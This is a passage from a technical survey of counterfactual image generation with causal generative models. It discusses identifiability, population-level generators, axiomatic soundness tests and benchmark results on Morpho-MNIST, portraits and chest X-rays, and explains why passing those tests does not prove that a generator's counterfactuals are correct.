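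If the user chooses age and sex, the generator must keep the young man male when it makes him old, because age does not affect sex in the graph. Both bounds on the probability that he stays male are therefore 1, but his hair may turn any colour. If the user adds hair colour, the bounds for turning grey follow from the two percentages. Between 20% and 40% of people would be grey when old but not when young, and dividing by the 80% who are not grey when young gives 0.25 to 0.50. The first generator in the table fails this standard and the other two pass. Someone who assumes that ageing never restores hair colour can narrow the range to 0.25.

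This standard is useful because it lets a user specify which features matter and find out how much the data leave undetermined. It doesn't guarantee that a particular edited portrait is correct, and it doesn't help with features that have no labels.

Stronger assumptions can restore a single answer, but invertible equations are not enough for images, just as they were not enough for the health scores at different doses. The noise is like a round cloud of points. Rotating the cloud only for old people leaves its shape unchanged, so the pictures of old people are as realistic as before, but each young face is now paired with a different old face.

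In *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) exclude such rotations by requiring the map from noise to images to move the noise as little as possible, measured by squared distance. If the noise is independent of the attributes and the distributions are smooth enough, exactly one such map exists for each combination of attributes. They argue that earlier generators offer no comparable guarantee and so can't support causal claims. Their guarantee holds only if the real process that produced the images also has this form. This assumption is hard to justify for human faces, and no collection of portraits can confirm it.

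### Population-level generators with the same name

Some recent papers on "counterfactual generation" avoid the problem because they make no claims about individuals. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (Dance, Orbanz and colleagues, 2026) aims to generate images with a chosen attribute without also importing whatever happens to go with it in the data. Its target is the distribution that the adjustment formula gives.

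The example uses portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The chosen attribute is the person's sex, and the formula averages over hair colour. Blond hair is more common among the women in these photographs than among the men. If 24% of the women and 4% of the men were blond, and there were as many women as men, the goal would be to generate portraits of women of whom 14% are blond.

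Dance and colleagues do not claim that their method produces "unit-level counterfactuals", which would require untestable assumptions about how different worlds are related. The method changes some real portraits of women, so its output looks like edits to individual faces, but which women lose their blond hair is a by-product of the flow. Dance and colleagues also note that the formula may not describe a causal intervention in such applications, since hair colour may not be a confounder. A developer can still use the method to produce balanced portraits.

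In *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also target the distribution of outcomes under an intervention, without using an explicit structural causal model. They compare their method with deep structural causal models on four properties, including whether it handles many kinds of intervention and whether it remains accurate in new environments. The comparison leaves out whether the method keeps the background factors of an observed case, which is the main thing a deep structural causal model adds.

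*De-Biasing Generative Models using Counterfactual Methods* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses "counterfactual" in a third sense. Its "counterfactual model" is a causal graph with an unwanted arrow removed. The generator then produces a new data set without that influence, so this sense too describes a population.

### Effectiveness, composition and reversibility

Nobody can photograph the same person at the same moment with a different age or sex, so researchers can't usually compare a generated image with the right answer. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) instead test properties that every correct answer must have, which they take from axioms for counterfactuals that David Galles and Judea Pearl published in 1998. Let F(x, a, b) be the image that the generator produces from image x when it changes the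 attribute from a to b.

- Effectiveness: the attribute of F(x, a, b) is b. A separately trained classifier usually checks this.
- Composition: F(x, a, a) = x. If nothing changes, the same image comes back.
- Reversibility: F(F(x, a, b), b, a) = x. Changing the attribute and then changing it back restores the original. This applies only if the equation for the image is invertible.

Monteiro and colleagues ran the tests on coloured handwritten digits. They included two generators that are useless by design. One returns every image unchanged, and the other is a VAE without its encoder, which generates a new image without using the original. Distances in the table measure how much images differ, so lower is better.

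| Generator | Effectiveness: correct digit after a change of digit | Composition: distance after a null change | Reversibility: distance after changing the digit and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the image unchanged | 10.5% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VAE without encoder | 97.1% | 19.04 | 19.04 |
| VAE | 98.7% | 5.98 | 7.67 |
| GAN | 94.3% | 4.92 | 9.22 |

A GAN trains a generator to produce images that a second network, trained to detect generated images, classifies as real. Each useless generator fails at least one test, so the tests are informative together. Repeating a test can reveal more. After ten null changes, the ordinary VAE's distance had risen to 17.36, close to that of the version without an encoder, because small errors had gradually erased the original digit.

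Improving a generator's score on one test can also worsen its score on another. For portraits, Monteiro and colleagues used a hierarchical VAE, which stores noise at several levels of detail. When it kept all 42 levels of the original's noise, the composition distance was 3.7, but requests to change a smile succeeded less well (an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect). When it kept only 8 levels, the F1 score rose to 0.93, but the distance worsened to 20.9. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the three scores can determine which of two generators is better only if one generator beats the other on all three.

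Researchers don't always report all three tests. Melistas and colleagues left out reversibility because some changes can't be undone. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves out composition on the grounds that it is ill-defined for generators that use guidance, a technique for making the requested attribute more pronounced. These omissions matter because a generator can do very well on effectiveness alone without using the original image.

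### Benchmark results

Melistas and colleagues compared three families of generator on digits, portraits and brain scans. On Morpho-MNIST they got these results:

| Generator | Thickness error after a change of thickness | Correct digit after a change of digit | Distance after a null change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.109 | 77.5% | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.086 | 97.2% | 0.44 |
| GAN | 0.228 | 45.1% | 3.81 |

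The hierarchical VAE was also best on most measures for the other data sets. It did worse on portraits with a graph of four attributes, where its F1 score was 0.65 for changes of age and 0.44 for changes to a beard. None of the generators worked well at a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels, which is small for a photograph.

Newer generators do much better. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested their flow on chest X-rays of 192 by 192 pixels. A classifier can identify a patient's recorded race from real X-rays with an AUC of 95.3% (100% is perfect and 50% is chance). When the models changed the patient's race, the AUC differed from this figure by 8.6 points on images from an earlier hierarchical VAE and by less than 0.1 on images from the flow. When they changed the disease, which should leave the signs of race alone, the differences were 16.0 and 0.6 points. The flow was slightly worse than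 the VAE at getting the patient's age right. On handwritten digits, *CounterFlow* (2026) reaches the requested class 99.6% of the time.

These scores depend on the classifier that checks the images. In the experiment with coloured digits, a classifier trained on data in which colour and digit were correlated was only 90.7% accurate on unbiased images, compared with 99.2% for one trained on unbiased data. An auditor with a biased data set may have only the less accurate kind of classifier.

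Some papers also measure realism, by comparing generated images with real ones, and minimality, by penalizing changes beyond the requested one. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024), which repaints parts of photographs to reduce social bias in image models, relies on scores for image quality. These scores show whether the pictures are good enough to train on, but not whether a picture shows what the same person would have looked like.

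### A wrong coupling that passes

A generator for Morpho-MNIST could learn everything correctly except that it reverses the sign of U_I for digits thicker than 2. As with the dose model that subtracted the noise at high doses, no comparison with real data can reveal the error. For the digit with thickness 1.5 and brightness 99, the generator infers U_I = 1. When it changes the thickness to 2.5, it uses U_I = −1 and makes the brightness 136 instead of 183.

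This generator passes all three tests:

- Effectiveness: the new digit has thickness 2.5, as requested. If the test also covers brightness, it compares the image with the generator's own figure of 136, and they match.
- Composition: with the thickness left at 1.5, the generator uses U_I = 1 and returns the original image.
- Reversibility: starting from thickness 2.5 and brightness 136, it infers U_I = 1 again, and changing the thickness back to 1.5 restores a brightness of 99.

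The generator that flips every smile when it changes a person's age passes for the same reason. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) notes that the three properties hold in all causal models. A wrong causal model therefore has them too. An exactly invertible generator always passes composition and reversibility, because decoding undoes encoding regardless of what the noise represents. So passing all three tests doesn't show that a generator's counterfactuals are right, although failing one can show that the generator is wrong. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn against taking good scores as evidence of causal validity, including in their own X-ray results.

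Developers choose the coupling for practical reasons, so the worry about it is more than theoretical. *CounterFlow* learns from pairs of images in different classes. Pairing images that look alike gives better results than pairing them at random, because the network has simpler paths to learn. This is a sensible way to train a generator, but ease of training is not evidence that the paired images show the same case in two worlds.

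### Simulated data with known equations

If researchers write the equations themselves, they can compute the true counterfactual and compare it with the generated image. Pawlowski and colleagues did this for Morpho-MNIST, increasing each digit's thickness by 2. The errors in the table are average differences per pixel.

| Model | Error when reproducing the original | Error against the true counterfactual |
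|---|---|---|
| Image independent of thickness and brightness | 4.50 | 41.6 |
| Image depends on both, but thickness does not affect brightness | 4.26 | 31.8 |
| Full causal graph | 4.43 | 17.6 |

The second model reproduces the original images best, but its counterfactuals are much worse than the full model's because it makes the digits thicker without making them brighter. Choosing between the two by how well they reproduce an unchanged image would therefore favor the model that is worse at generating counterfactuals.

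De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used a simpler simulation, in which every case is an ellipse with its own hidden width and height. The model is given one point on the ellipse and its angle, and must predict where the point would have been at every other angle. When the angle was independent of the ellipse's shape, an earlier invertible model had an average error of 607%. Their flow reduced this to 0.76%. An ordinary flow, without the least-movement requirement that gives the method its guarantee, reached 2.3%, so most of the improvement over the earlier model did not come from that requirement.

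A simulation can catch a wrong coupling that the other tests miss. But success shows only that a method finds the right answer when the world follows equations like the simulated ones. For real medical images, *To do(x) or not to do(x)* has to check instead whether the attributes of a generated image are related as the assumed graph requires. This again tests whether the image agrees with the model, not whether it is correct for the patient.

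Real data occasionally provide an approximate counterfactual. For age, Pawlowski and colleagues suggest using a second brain scan of the same person, taken a few years later. A generator that predicts the second scan from the first has passed a test that one with the wrong coupling could fail. The comparison is not exact, because the person may also have fallen ill or changed their habits between scans. There is no similar second scan for sex or race.
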